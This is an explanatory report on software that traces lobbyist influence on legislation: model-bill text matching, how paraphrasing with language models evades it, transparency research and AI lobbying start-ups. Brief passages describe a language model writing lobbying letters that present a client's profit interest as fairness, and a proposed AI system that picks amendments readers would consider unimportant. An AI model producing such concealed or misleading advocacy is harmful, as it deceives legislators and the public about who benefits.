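In the United States, public officials who sue for defamation must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, under the Supreme Court's 1964 decision in *New York Times v. Sullivan*. That rule protects honest mistakes, but if a publisher knew that 95% of a tool's flags were unconfirmed and printed them as fact anyway, the politician would have a useful argument that the publisher was reckless. English law gives publishers less protection. They must generally prove that a damaging statement is substantially true or rely on another defence, such as a reasonable belief that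 publication was in the public interest. Records of who checked a match and what the politician said in reply would help with the public interest defence.

A language model can make up a passage or misread a real one, while a program that looks for shared words can return only passages that exist. In 2023 the Australian mayor Brian Hood threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely described him as having gone to prison over a bribery scheme that he had helped to expose. The same confusion would be especially harmful in a database of lobbying, where whistleblowers, critics and investigators are named in the same documents as the people they accuse.

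Newer models that work from supplied documents should make fewer mistakes of this kind. A publisher can also require the model to give an exact quotation for every link, then use ordinary software to confirm that the quotation appears in the source. That would catch an invented passage but not a genuine sentence about Hood and bribery that the model had misunderstood, so a person would still have to read the quotations.

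Errors can also outlast the organisation that published them. The Center for Public Integrity's *You elected them to write new laws*, part of the 2019 investigation, now carries a notice that the centre closed in 2025 and dissolved in July 2026. Another organisation's newsroom preserves the site as an archive. *USA TODAY* and *The Arizona Republic* can still correct their own versions of the stories, but a legislator who finds a mistake on the archived site can no longer ask the centre's newsroom to investigate.

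## How can lobbyists, donors and legislators avoid being detected?

Suppose the Landlords' League learns that reporters compare every housing bill with the model bills on its website. It could reword a model bill before sending it to Representative Marsh, take the model bills offline, describe its lobbying more vaguely in its reports, or have a friendly non-profit make the donations and phone calls. Much of this is legal, and people also do it for ordinary reasons, so a missing match or a vague report isn't a sign of guilt.

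### How much rewording a match can survive

Local alignment weakens gradually as a drafter changes words. Under the Legislative Influence Detector's original rules, a matching word earns 2 points and a changed word costs 1. If a drafter replaces a fraction *p* of the words one for one, the average score per word is:

2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

A 200-word passage scores 400 when copied exactly and 280 when a fifth of its words are replaced. It falls to the suggested cutoff of 100 only when half the words are replaced. Shorter passages reach the cutoff when a smaller share of their words is replaced, about one in nine for a 60-word passage.

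Unbroken strings disappear much faster. If the changes fall at random, a six-word string stays intact with probability (1 − *p*)⁶, because all six words must be unchanged. The table applies both formulas to the 200-word passage.

| Words replaced | Alignment score | Six-word strings that survive | Ten-word strings that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 340 | 53% | 35% |
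| 20% | 280 | 26% | 11% |
| 30% | 220 | 12% | 3% |
| 50% | 100 | 2% | 0.1% |

The *USA TODAY* and *Arizona Republic* system excluded any bill that didn't share a six-word string with a model, and strings of ten or more words raised a bill's score. Random changes would seldom remove every six-word string from a long passage, but they would quickly lower the score. Changing every sixth word would defeat the six-word test, because no shared string would be longer than five words, even though 83% of the text would be the same. The passage would still score about 300 points under local alignment.

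The formula applies only if the words stay in order, but a real paraphrase often moves them. The League's sentence, "A tenant shall file any claim for mould within one year", could become "For any mould claim, the tenant has one year to file", which keeps eight of the eleven words. If the other three words were replaced without reordering the rest, the score would be 13. The reordered sentence scores only 4, the same as "one year" alone.

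### When rewriting is cheap

A language model can now write 50 versions of a 1,200-word bill, about 60,000 words in total, in minutes. In 2015 the detector's developers thought the effort of this rewriting would protect the public. According to Data Science for Social Good, a lobbyist would have to rewrite a bill 50 times to pass it in all 50 states without detection.

The best recent measurements of how such rewriting affects detection come from PAN, a series of contests for text-analysis software. The tests used scientific papers, and no comparable test on bills appears to exist. In *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had language models reword paragraphs from one paper and insert them into another. A program from 2012 that looks for shared strings of words found 8% of the copied text, compared with 35% on an older collection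 made before such models existed.

An embedding model called Linq found 82% of the reworded text, but its precision was only 58%. Nearly every system missed more when the language model was told to rewrite the text more heavily.

The contest included genuine paragraphs that a language model had reworded without copying anything from the other paper. Two of the embedding systems flagged these paragraphs more often than the copied ones, one of them about twice as often. The organisers suspected this was because they had paired papers on similar subjects. Such systems could similarly flag two unrelated bills on mould claims as copies.

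By the following year, the organisers considered marking the exact boundaries of a copied passage less useful, because heavy paraphrasing leaves little shared wording (*Overview of PAN 2026*, 2026). They tested the earlier step of finding the source. Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues had language models merge two to four papers into a new one, then asked contestants to find the originals among 100,000 papers (*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, 2026).

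| Method | Sources in the top 10 results | Sources in the top 100 results |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 58% | 78% |
| Embeddings alone | 45% | 73% |
| Best combination of the two | 85% | 96% |

Keyword search did surprisingly well because paraphrasing often leaves technical terms unchanged. Bills also contain such terms, and a drafter can't freely replace a phrase that courts have interpreted. But these figures are probably optimistic, because the organisers favoured generated papers that still contained traces of their sources. On a second set without that selection, keyword search put 73% of the sources in its top 100. Somebody would still have to read those 100 results, at most four of which are correct.

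The developers' 2015 argument isn't completely obsolete, because a rewritten bill also needs legal checking. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* summarises Politico's reporting on the lawyers who prepare legislation for the US House. One person who has advised their office said it spends longer fixing AI-drafted bills than it would take to write them from scratch. The errors included a definition of "state" that left out Washington, DC. If a chatbot changed "tenant" to "occupant" in the League's bill, the time limit might also apply to lodgers. Each of fifty versions would need its own check, although better models should reduce that work as well.

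Rewording can also happen without any intention to hide. Congressional staff and outside groups both use chatbots to draft bills. House guidance lets a chatbot help with a bill but not finalise it. *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that nobody questioned for the article knew of anyone the House or Senate had formally disciplined for breaking AI rules. An aide who pastes in the League's model bill and asks for a bill in the state's usual style may accidentally erase most of the matching text. False positives are also possible, because two aides who give the same chatbot similar instructions may get similar bills without ever seeing a model bill.

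Looking for signs of AI writing wouldn't solve this. In a 2022 experiment by Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, reprinted in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), 105 people tried to identify machine-paraphrased text and were right 53% of the time. Sometimes a writer is careless, as when an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna left a time stamp and the words "Claude responded" in the public summary of an amendment. But that shows only that the aide used a chatbot, not whose ideas went into the text.

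### Keeping the model bill private

Keeping a model bill private, as Workday did at first, leaves text-matching tools with nothing to compare legislation against. But a model bill is useful only if sponsors receive it, and any sponsor may leak it, as MEPs did with the lobbyists' amendments that LobbyPlag analysed.

A state's drafting files may also reveal a bill's source, as Wisconsin's have. In Illinois, however, who requested a bill and which alternatives the drafters rejected stay confidential even after the bill is introduced, according to the Center for Public Integrity. A reporter there would probably need a leak or a sponsor willing to talk to identify the source.

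### Leaving lobbying out of the reports

Some lobbying never appears in disclosures because it falls below the federal thresholds, and state rules also have gaps. *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, a 2023 essay on Schneier on Security, notes that North Dakota requires lobbying reports only once a year, by which time legislators have probably already voted. Nine states did not make lobbyists report their pay, and many did not count public testimony to a legislature as lobbying.

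A report can also be complete but too vague to find. In the filing on Microsoft that cainhillier examined, a search for AI issues found one section but missed two others that were probably also relevant. One listed two patent bills, and the other listed only "issues related to antitrust and competition policy". Adding the antitrust phrase to the search would have returned many unrelated reports. The form allows such vague wording, and nothing suggests that the lobbyists used it to avoid searches.

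Failing to register as a lobbyist when the law requires it is an offence, but prosecutions are rare. In 2020 the lobbyist Jack Abramoff, who had already been imprisoned over an earlier corruption scandal, pleaded guilty to lobbying for the marijuana industry without registering. Criminal investigators can obtain emails and question witnesses, whereas the classifier for undisclosed lobbying can only flag bills that look as though they attracted lobbyists.

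### Sending money and requests through others

Tools that link donations to votes depend on the donor's name appearing in the records. In Ohio, the electricity company FirstEnergy and its affiliates paid about $60 million to Generation Now, a non-profit that didn't have to name its donors. Larry Householder, a state legislator, secretly controlled the non-profit. The money helped him become speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives and pass a 2019 law that subsidised two nuclear power plants. In 2023 a federal jury convicted him of racketeering conspiracy. A database of campaign donations would not have contained those payments, so better entity resolution, which links records of the same company, would not have revealed them.

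Money can also go unnoticed because researchers study the wrong donations. For years, studies of Congress concentrated on political action committees, which pool donations from a group's supporters, and mostly failed to find that the money systematically changed legislators' behaviour. Lobbyists were also giving their own money, but these donations were hard to track until a 2007 law required lobbyists to report them. Amy McKay used the new records in *What do campaign contributions buy?* and found that health lobbyists gave significantly more to members of the committees drafting the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, than they gave to other members or at other times.

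A lobbyist can do more for a campaign by hosting a fundraiser than by writing a cheque. Donation records name the guests who gave, but usually not the host who invited them. McKay's *The Effect of Lobbyist Fundraising on Legislators* found that lobbyists who held fundraisers for members of the committee that wrote the health bill were four times as likely as others who lobbied the committee to have their requests introduced as amendments. The fundraisers may have bought some of that help, but lobbyists also prefer to raise money for members who already agree with them.

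### Small changes with large effects

McKay also coined the word "microlegislation" for small pieces of proposed law that serve a narrow interest, sometimes in unexpected ways. Suppose Marsh's bill gives tenants one year to file a claim "from the day the tenant discovers the mould". A lobbyist gets this changed to "from the day the mould appears". If the mould grows behind a wardrobe for 14 months before the tenant finds it, the deadline has already passed.

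The amendment is much too short to reach an alignment score of 100, and it would hardly change the embedding of the whole bill. A human reader could easily mistake it for tidying up.

In their 2023 essay, the data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier warned that AI could mass-produce such changes. They described a system with three parts. A language model would propose many small amendments and predict which ones a reader would consider unimportant. An economic model would estimate how much each amendment was worth to the client. A third program would use data on legislators, donors and past votes to suggest whom to approach and how. People would still have to provide money and personal access, so Sanders and Schneier expected the system to help mainly those who already had both.

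Human lobbyists have done something like this. Schneier on Security gives the example of a 2013 Massachusetts bill that restricted commercial use of schoolchildren's data. It appealed to privacy campaigners, but Microsoft's lobbyists were behind it and wanted to keep Google Docs out of classrooms.

McKay's evidence is more systematic. She compared written requests from 866 groups with 564 amendments that senators offered to the health bill in committee, partly using plagiarism software, according to the University of Exeter's *New research shows “stunning influence” of health lobbyists over US politicians*. Special-interest money was more likely to accompany apparently innocuous phrases. But most of those phrases never made it into the bill, so this is better evidence of attempts than of successes. The method worked only because the groups had put their requests in writing.

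There is much less evidence of this being done with AI. Sanders and Schneier had not seen lobbying firms use AI this way when The Washington Times (2023) covered their warning. *AI Will Write Complex Laws* (Sanders and Schneier, 2025) describes a law written with ChatGPT that a Brazilian municipality passed later in 2023. The legislators who voted on it didn't know ChatGPT had been used, which shows how easily AI-written text can pass unnoticed, but the case doesn't involve a lobbyist or a hidden benefit. The Politico reporting shows that outside groups now draft bills with chatbots, but no public case appears to show anyone using AI to search for a tiny, profitable change and getting it into law.

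That absence is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a successful change of this kind would be hard to notice. Models have improved greatly since 2023, so technical limits are unlikely to be holding lobbyists back. Legislative staff could use the same models to ask who would gain from each amendment. They would need time for this, which is one reason Sanders and Schneier want narrower bills and a longer wait between amendments and votes. Schneier also thought that wealthy interests might be best placed to use both the writing and detection tools.

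### Why did matches with the Workday model fall?

Documented examples of lobbyists changing their methods because of a detection tool are hard to find. The best candidate is the drop in bills resembling Workday's model bill, from five in 2024 to one in 2025. Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocacy groups may have contributed.

The fall may simply reflect very small numbers and incomplete data, which stop in mid-April 2025. If legislators had kept copying the model at the 2023–2024 average of four bills a year, and had introduced 70% of the year's bills by mid-April, the expected number of matches would be 2.8. There would then be about a 23% chance of seeing one match or none. The 2025 bills had also had less time to acquire matching text through amendments. But the Lawyers' Committee model had five matches in the same period, so legislators hadn't stopped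 copying model bills in general.

If the fall was real, publicity is a plausible cause. After The Record published its investigation in March 2024, a sponsor who used the text risked appearing in a story about corporate influence. Opposition is just as plausible a cause, but it is hard to separate from publicity because opponents could also learn from the investigation which bills to fight. Asking the 2024 sponsors why they did or didn't try again would be a good test.

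Rewording would be the most worrying explanation for anyone who relies on these tools. Connecticut's SB 2 borrowed from Workday but has fewer than ten matching sentences. If sponsors had started to paraphrase, the 2025 bills should contain fewer of Workday's sentences but keep its main idea, that the rules cover only software that is the "controlling factor" in a decision. Researchers could search for that idea and count the bills that fell just below the ten-match threshold. Nobody appears to have published such a check, so there is no evidence that rewording happened.

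Legislators may also have lost interest or found a better text. Colorado passed a broad law on AI in May 2024, which gave sponsors elsewhere an enacted statute to copy. In that case, both the wording and the central idea of Workday's model would become less common. Publicity, opposition and a new template could all have contributed, and one match in 2025 is too little evidence to separate their effects.

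### What would make evasion harder

Matching text by meaning is the obvious response to rewording, and the PAN results suggest combining it with keyword search. *Agent-Enhanced Large Language Models for Researching Political Institutions* (2025) proposes letting a language model run such searches on legislation, using functions that calculate text similarity and a database it can search by meaning.

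*U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) maps copying between states' advice to schools by counting both identical strings of words and sentences with similar meanings. Comparing the two counts could help to identify paraphrasing, because two documents with many similar sentences but few shared strings may be a source and a reworded copy. They may also be independent attempts to give the same sensible advice, so this method needs more human checking than a search for exact copies.

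LobbyBack reconstructs an unseen model bill from the bills based on it, which helps when the model is secret but is fragile if sponsors also reword the text. Suppose sponsors in different states each replace a random 10% of the League's words. Any given word has an 81% chance of surviving in both of two bills, and a four-word string has a 43% chance. LobbyBack groups bills that share at least half of a set of distinctive strings of four or more words, so it could easily miss the connection.

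If a search by meaning grouped the bills first, LobbyBack's reconstruction would withstand rewording much better. When five versions each replace 30% of the words, at least three keep the original word 84% of the time, which is enough for LobbyBack's majority vote. LobbyBack would still have nothing to compare if only one bill were introduced in one state.

GAO's audits check what lobbyists filed, so finding people who never registered would require an independent list of contacts, such as officials' calendars or visitor logs. In the EU, anyone can already compare MEPs' published meetings with the lobbying register, although some contacts are missing and names are inconsistent. Software could also look for unusual spending by groups that benefit from an amendment, but Sanders and Schneier point out that the amendment may already be law by the time the software finds any.

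The most direct remedy is to make legislators name outside drafters. Dawn Penich-Thacker, an Arizona campaigner, suggested stating the origin of a model bill in the bill's notes. This would work no matter how thoroughly someone had reworded the text, and an honest sponsor would only have to add one line. Since late 2023, the European Parliament's rules have required the MEP in charge of a report to list the organisations and people who gave input on it. The list doesn't show which words came from whom, and each MEP is responsible for drawing up their own.

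Any rule requiring sponsors to disclose outside drafting has to define what counts. A whole model bill clearly does, but a paragraph taken from another state's statute is harder to classify. A lobbyist the sponsor has never heard of may have written it, and a chatbot may have reworded it since. Some sponsors may not remember where a bill came from. Dishonest ones could leave the disclosure blank, and the omission would be hard to prove in states that keep drafting files confidential.

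Putting the duty on lobbyists would avoid some of these problems, because they know what they sent. Sanders and Schneier suggest that lobbyists publish a short summary of what they asked for within a few days of each meeting. If the rule also covered draft text, researchers could compare it with the bill while legislators were still debating it. But the rule would miss groups that only post model bills online, unless the law defined lobbying more broadly. Chris Taylor's Wisconsin proposal to register groups like ALEC would have closed part of that gap. It would also have required the groups and legislators to report any travel costs the groups covered.

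## Do these tools strengthen incumbents or their challengers?

Most of the records these tools use exist only for incumbents. Suppose Representative Marsh is running for re-election against Dana Reyes, who has never held office. Anyone can search Marsh's votes, bills, gifts and shareholdings, but Reyes has no votes or bills. A website that checked both candidates might show twelve warnings for Marsh and none for Reyes, even if Reyes used to work for the Landlords' League. A tool could still examine donations to Reyes's campaign and the investments that candidates for Congress have to declare.

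These tools should help challengers, especially those with little money. A well-funded campaign can already pay a researcher to spend weeks reading an opponent's record. With a free searchable database, Reyes could find Marsh's missed votes in an evening.

Incumbents have advantages of their own. Marsh has paid staff who can answer a reporter's questions, look for an innocent explanation of a match, or write bills that aren't based on anyone's model bill. Incumbents also write the disclosure rules. In 2012 the US Congress passed the STOCK Act, which required a searchable public database of financial disclosures. A year later Congress repealed that requirement, along with a plan to put most congressional staff members' disclosures online. Members' reports still go online, but without the database, reporters who want to count investments in AI companies have to extract much of the data themselves.

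A government can also turn an official integrity agency on its opponents. Ukraine's agency, for example, uses software to give each legislator's asset declaration a risk score. If the director of such an agency answered to the governing party, the director could investigate every opposition member with a high score and ignore governing-party members with high scores. The scores would make the choice of targets look neutral.

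Nobody appears to have measured whether one of these tools has changed an election result, or whether having more staff helps a legislator survive exposure. Researchers have measured which legislators rely on model bills and how other kinds of publicity affected politicians, which gives a rough idea of who might gain.

### Which legislators use model bills?

A search for model bills would probably expose some incumbents much more than others. *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2014) studied an internal ALEC scorecard from 1995 that listed 231 cases of a state enacting one of the group's model bills. It compared 49 states, using a survey in which legislators reported how they spent their time. The statistical model predicted 14 ALEC laws in states where legislators spent the least time on policy, compared with campaigning and helping constituents, and about two where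 they spent the most. States with conservative governments, or with less money for each legislator's staff and support, also enacted more ALEC bills.

Many state legislators have little help. In a summary for LSE (2014), Hertel-Fernandez noted that legislators in 16 states spent only about half their working time on legislative work, earned barely $20,000 a year and had very few staff. Gene Whisnant, an Oregon representative, called ALEC "a great resource" in 2012. Outside the legislative session, his staff were his wife, who worked half-time, and an aide who worked three days a week.

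Hertel-Fernandez also calculated what share of the bills introduced or sponsored by each of 1,236 legislators in ten states matched an ALEC model. Legislators who chaired or vice-chaired committees, and so had more staff and expertise, relied on ALEC less.

| Legislator | Predicted share of bills that match an ALEC model |
|---|---|
| No committee leadership posts | 17% |
| Three or more posts | 7% |
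| Most conservative, with no posts | 35% |
| Most conservative, with three or more posts | 10% |

Ideology mattered more than party. The predicted share was 22 percentage points higher for the most conservative legislator than for the most liberal, but only 7 points higher for Republicans than for others. One sentence in the article reverses the party result, but its table and the rest of its text show that Republicans used more. About 36% of non-Republican legislators had sponsored at least one ALEC bill. Patrick Hope, a Virginia Democrat, thought some progressive colleagues did so because they lacked the staff to find out what the bills would do.

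The bottom two rows of the table are less certain than the top two. In those rows, a lack of committee posts appears to make the most difference to conservatives, but the term that tests this was barely larger than its standard error (0.092 against 0.087), so the pattern could easily be chance. Committee chairs also differ from other members in ways besides staff, since they usually belong to the majority party and may have their own plans for legislation. The study counted posts, not years in office, so it is only indirect evidence that inexperienced legislators use more model bills.

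If the pattern still holds, a text-matching tool would give Reyes more material if Marsh were a junior member with one aide than if Marsh chaired the housing committee. A chair with several lawyers could have them write a new bill based on the League's idea. Publicity about model bills might therefore strengthen senior incumbents at the expense of junior ones, without helping challengers much.

The evidence covers only one year and one conservative group. A tool that also searched for model bills from trade unions or environmental groups would flag a different mix of people. The state pattern persisted to some extent, with a correlation of 0.43 between states' ALEC enactments in 1995 and in 2009.

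### Does exposure cost politicians their seats?

Exposure might make politicians behave better in office or help voters replace them. The best-known evidence that voters react comes from Brazil, where in 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by lottery had spent federal money. The economists Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan compared municipalities whose audits came out before the 2004 mayoral elections with those whose audits came out afterwards. When auditors had found two violations involving corruption, publishing them before the election reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. The effect was stronger where a local radio station could report the findings. Mayors with clean audits seemed to benefit from publicity in those places, so exposure can also help an honest incumbent.

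The Brazilian result only partly applies to automated tools. Auditors in Brazil inspected accounts and reported specific sums missing. A tool that matches 180 words of Marsh's bill to the League's model has found something legal that many voters may not mind. The Brazilian news also reached people by radio, while most of these tools are websites people have to visit. The closest equivalent would be a confirmed investigation that began with a software tip and appeared on local television.

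The lottery matters too, because it prevented officials from choosing whom to audit. An integrity agency could similarly guard against political use by publishing its scoring rules and picking some cases at random. How auditors are appointed also matters. Daniel Hidalgo, Júlio Canello and Renato Lima-de-Oliveira studied Brazil's state audit courts, which assign cases to auditors at random. Auditors whom politicians had appointed with few restrictions punished lawbreaking politicians less often than career officials did, especially politicians from their own party. This is evidence that a politicised agency shields its allies. It is harder to measure whether such an agency also invents cases against its opponents.

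Challengers don't always gain when an incumbent loses support. In a field experiment in Mexico, Alberto Chong and colleagues gave voters information about corruption in their local government. Support for the incumbents' parties fell, but so did turnout and the number of votes for challengers. Some voters may have concluded that all politicians were corrupt. A website full of warnings about incumbents could have a similar effect, especially if many of the warnings are wrong.

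Other voters may not react at all. In 2019, Thad Dunning and colleagues published the combined results of randomised trials in several countries that gave people non-partisan information about politicians' performance. They found no overall effect on how people voted. Those trials delivered the information directly to voters, so a website that most voters never open would probably have even less influence unless journalists or campaigns spread its findings.

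### When party leaders are the audience

In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) tested something that looks more like an automated transparency tool. With VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, they created web pages about 144 randomly chosen delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly. The pages showed debates, transcripts of the delegates' questions to ministers, and scorecards of their performance. The other delegates got no pages.

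On average, the pages had no clear effect on how delegates behaved. But in places with more internet subscribers, delegates with pages became more cautious. At a subscription rate of about 8%, the level in Vietnam's two largest cities, they asked significantly fewer questions than delegates without pages, and their direct criticism of ministers was more than 12% lower.

Delegates with pages were also 10% less likely to be re-elected in 2011. Malesky and colleagues found that officials were less likely to nominate them again, or moved them to districts that were harder to win. They found no sign that voters had turned against the delegates. The researchers call the findings on caution and re-election "more speculative" than the main test, which found no average effect. James Anderson disputes their conclusion in *Sunshine works*, a reply published by the World Bank.

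Vietnam has one legal party, which decides who may run, so the result does not show that publicity would end a critic's career in California or Brussels. But party leaders in democracies have some similar powers, as they may choose candidates, rank them on a party list or hand out committee seats. The prototype of CalMatters' Digital Democracy database alerted its users when a member broke with their party. Reporters could use those alerts to find stories, but party leaders could also use them to identify possible rebels. Leaders probably already know who rebelled on a major bill, but a list covering every minor vote in a year could be new to them.

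Publicity can also encourage more activity without improving it. Malesky and colleagues describe a pilot study in Uganda in which members of parliament who were told they would receive scorecards became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. The increase could reflect better representation, or longer speeches from members who wanted a higher score.

### What changed in California

California's Digital Democracy is the best recent example of an automated tool that embarrassed legislators. In its database of a million votes cast since 2017, Democrats, who control the legislature, had voted "no" less than 1% of the time. CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* reported that at least 15 bills had died in a year because members didn't vote.

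One was Alexandra's Law, which would have required judges to warn people convicted of fentanyl crimes that they could face a murder charge if they sold the drug again and somebody died. Twenty-two senators from both parties co-authored the bill. It failed in committee when four Democrats who opposed it didn't vote. Its main author, Senator Tom Umberg, also a Democrat, said the system should "probably" change.

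The figures varied among incumbents. Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the Assembly, did not vote on 564 occasions in a year, or 17% of the time. Mike McGuire, the leader of the Senate, did not vote on 30 occasions, or 1% of the time. An opponent of Rivas could use his figure against him, while McGuire could advertise his own. Neither figure shows how often the member avoided a difficult decision, since a speaker may miss votes because of other duties.

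CalMatters reported soon after the launch that the stories had led legislators to call for changes. A year after its original investigation, it found that legislators were still avoiding difficult votes, and several then promised to do better. So the clearest recorded effects are public statements. CalMatters built the database, published the investigation and reported on its impact, so it would be useful for someone else to check these findings.

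The policy did change in November 2024, when California's voters approved Proposition 36, which included a similar warning about murder charges. But prosecutors and large retailers had backed that measure as part of a wider campaign on drugs and theft, and it would probably have reached the ballot without Digital Democracy. Crediting the tool with the result would be a mistake, like crediting a lobbyist with every law the lobbyist wanted.

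A better test would compare how often each member failed to vote on close bills before and after the stories, leaving out days when the member was away. A legislature without such a database could serve as a comparison. The California data for this test exist, but no such study appears to have been published. A study of election results would be harder, because few California incumbents face a close race and many things affect the outcome.

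Legislators notice how the database ranks them. CalMatters collected jokes from several about its list of the most talkative members, including Joe Patterson, who said he was trying to work his way up. Chris Ward explained that he came first among Assembly Democrats because he had presided over the chamber for a year, and every procedural sentence counted. Their jokes show how easily a statistic could reward the wrong thing if members took it seriously.

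### Can donors use transparency to check what they paid for?

Some critics argue that open records help lobbyists more than voters. *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (2019), by James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli, compares legislatures with elections before the secret ballot. When voting was open, someone who bribed a voter could see whether the voter kept the bargain. The secret ballot made bribery less attractive because the buyer could no longer check. On this view, reforms in 1970 that put more congressional votes on the public record gave lobbyists the proof they needed to reward friends and punish enemies.

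Automated tools could make the checking even easier. Suppose the Landlords' League has given money to 60 of the chamber's 100 members. An alignment meter, which compares each member's votes with an organisation's positions, would show in seconds which of the 60 usually voted the League's way. The League could then stop giving to the others. Reyes could use the same page to see that Marsh votes with the League, but the information may be more useful to the League.

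But the League can already monitor legislators without a database. If it cares about 20 bills a year, it has to follow only 2,000 votes, which one employee could record in a few days. Its lobbyists also sit in the hearings and talk to members' staff. A tenants' group run by volunteers can't afford to do any of this, so it learns more from a free database than the League does.

This reply is strong for recorded votes on major bills but weaker for information that even a lobbyist would find expensive to collect, such as every remark about housing in thousands of hours of video, or which members have started to receive money from a rival group. The group that learns more also doesn't necessarily gain more. The League can withdraw donations from a member who disappoints it, while the tenants may have only a few hundred votes in each district.

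If votes were secret, voters would no longer know how members voted, but the League could still find out from a member privately or from a friendly colleague who reported on the others. Nobody appears to have measured how much donors use automated tools to monitor legislators, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Suresh and colleagues, who matched MEPs with lobbies, acknowledged a related risk that their results could give lobbies hints about which political groups to approach. They accepted the risk because they thought the public should be aware of these connections. Their published results cover only whole parties, though, and a pharmaceutical lobbyist probably already knows that parties on the right tend to be more sympathetic.

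A list of individual MEPs would be more useful to a lobbyist, even with a high error rate. At the threshold the researchers chose, the average lobby with a Twitter account would get about 35 flagged MEPs, only two of them confirmed by a retweet. A lobbyist looking for allies could call all 35 in a week and lose only a few minutes on each wrong name, but a newspaper couldn't responsibly print all 35 names as suspects.

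### Lobbyists' own software

Lobbyists can also use tools designed for lobbying. In an early test, described in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) asked a language model whether a bill in Congress might affect a company, giving it the bill's title, summary and subjects, and the company's description of its own business.

In 485 test cases, GPT-3.5 was right 75.1% of the time. Answering "not relevant" for every bill would have been right 70.9% of the time, or in about 20 fewer cases. The previous version of the model was right 52.2% of the time.

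When the model classified a bill as relevant, Nay also had it write to the bill's sponsor. One letter, written in the name of the drug company Alkermes, supported a bill that would have required Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, to negotiate drug prices. A drug company's lobbyist would be unlikely to send that letter. Nay then told the model that the company wanted higher profits and less regulation, and instructed it to give broader reasons for its proposals. In the next letter, the model wrote that negotiators should take account of research and marketing costs, and presented this as a way to make prices fair.

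These results are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved so much. The jump from 52% to 75% between two versions was a better guide to what followed than either score. By 2026, start-ups were selling the whole sequence of tasks as a service.

One of these companies, Fed10, advertises "AI agents that replace your policy consultants", according to Altss' *Fed10*. Its software monitors bills in Congress and all fifty states and classifies each as a threat or an opportunity for a client. It then drafts an amendment and suggests whom to call and what to say. According to a flattering profile, YesPress' *Fed10* (2026), the founders started the company after their paid consultants missed a last-minute committee change that killed a Nevada bill the founders supported.

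Fed10 says it caught one bill that would have cost a client $10 million a year. The profile names neither the bill nor the client, and it doesn't give the rate of missed bills or false alarms. A client would want both figures, since a company that relies on the software may stop paying people to look for bills it misses. Even so, the service is plausible, because current models can read and compare bills cheaply and most businesses would otherwise miss most of what state legislatures do.

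Another start-up, Locke, combines AI agents with human lobbyists and works mainly for young companies. Its investor, Y Combinator, says on its web page *Locke* that the company had revenue of more than $500,000 a year six weeks after a quiet launch, when it had two employees. That is about $42,000 a month, less than two of the largest retainers that established lobbying firms charge, according to YesPress. Locke says it wants success in government to depend on "what you make, not who you know", but it also employs lobbyists to arrange meetings.

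Cheaper lobbying could weaken the largest companies' advantage by helping smaller firms, non-profits and individuals. Nay raised this possibility in 2023, but noted that campaign donations probably influence legislators more than any letter a model could write. MyCapitol.ai is meant to help the less wealthy side. It tracks bills and the topics that donors and lobbyists are working on, and uses Anthropic's Claude to draft letters, policy briefs and sample bill text. Its founder noticed during a Senate fellowship that industry lobbyists were much better than advocacy groups at reaching the right people, according to Congressional Data Coalition's *MyCapitol.ai, a digital advocacy platform*.

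If the Landlords' League and the tenants' group both bought such software, the tenants would probably gain more from the alerts, because the League already employs someone to read bills. The League would gain more from the list of people to call, because it has donors and former officials whose calls legislators return. Which group gained more overall would depend on whether the tenants had been losing because they heard about bills too late or because legislators ignored their objections.

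Incumbents can use the same services. MyCapitol.ai is also meant for congressional staff, and an aide could use any of these tools to find out who wants an amendment. California Senator Scott Wilk said at a CalMatters event that he recommends Digital Democracy to people who visit the Capitol to lobby. A public database that helps a parent prepare for a two-minute speech will also help a professional lobbyist.

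### Who pays for the watching?

Public tools have a weaker source of income than services sold to companies. Suppose Marsh's bill would save 500 landlords $2,000 each and cost 100,000 tenants $10 each. Each side has $1 million at stake. Each landlord would sensibly pay $100 for software that helps pass the bill, raising $50,000 in total. Few tenants would pay for a tool that might save them $10, especially since they would benefit just as much if someone else paid.

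| Tool | Who pays | Who uses it | What it gives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative Influence Detector | A university fellowship built it | Reporters and researchers | Matching passages in bills and models |
| Digital Democracy | Grants and donations to CalMatters | The public, with tip sheets for newsrooms | Votes, speeches, donations and gifts |
| Fed10 | Businesses | The businesses that pay | Alerts, draft amendments and names to call |
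| Locke | Mostly young companies | The companies that pay | Research, lobbying and contract proposals |

The commercial products are also more useful before a vote, when a client can still change the bill. Most of the public tools described so far help identify who shaped a bill afterwards. Digital Democracy is a partial exception, because anyone can use it to follow a bill still in committee.

Free tools have often depended on organisations that didn't last. The Legislative Influence Detector, for example, searched state bills that the Sunlight Foundation had collected, according to Data Science for Social Good. A tool like this needs new bills every year, new model bills whenever an interest group writes one, and money for a server. The code is still public and other researchers have built on the method, but no published count from the detector appears to cover bills introduced after 2016.

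In September of that year, Sunlight stopped building tools and maintaining databases. Its chairman, Mike Klein, said that rapid innovation elsewhere had made its early role less urgent, Poynter (2016) reported. But Nonprofit Quarterly reported that the foundation had failed to find a suitable executive director and laid off about 20% of its staff. In its closing statement, the Sunlight Foundation (2020) said that it was no longer essential because so many others were doing similar work.

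That was partly true, because other organisations rescued several of the Sunlight Foundation's projects. A list from the foundation shows that the newsroom ProPublica took over its data service on Congress. The Center for Responsive Politics, now called OpenSecrets, took over Political Party Time, which tracked politicians' fundraising events.

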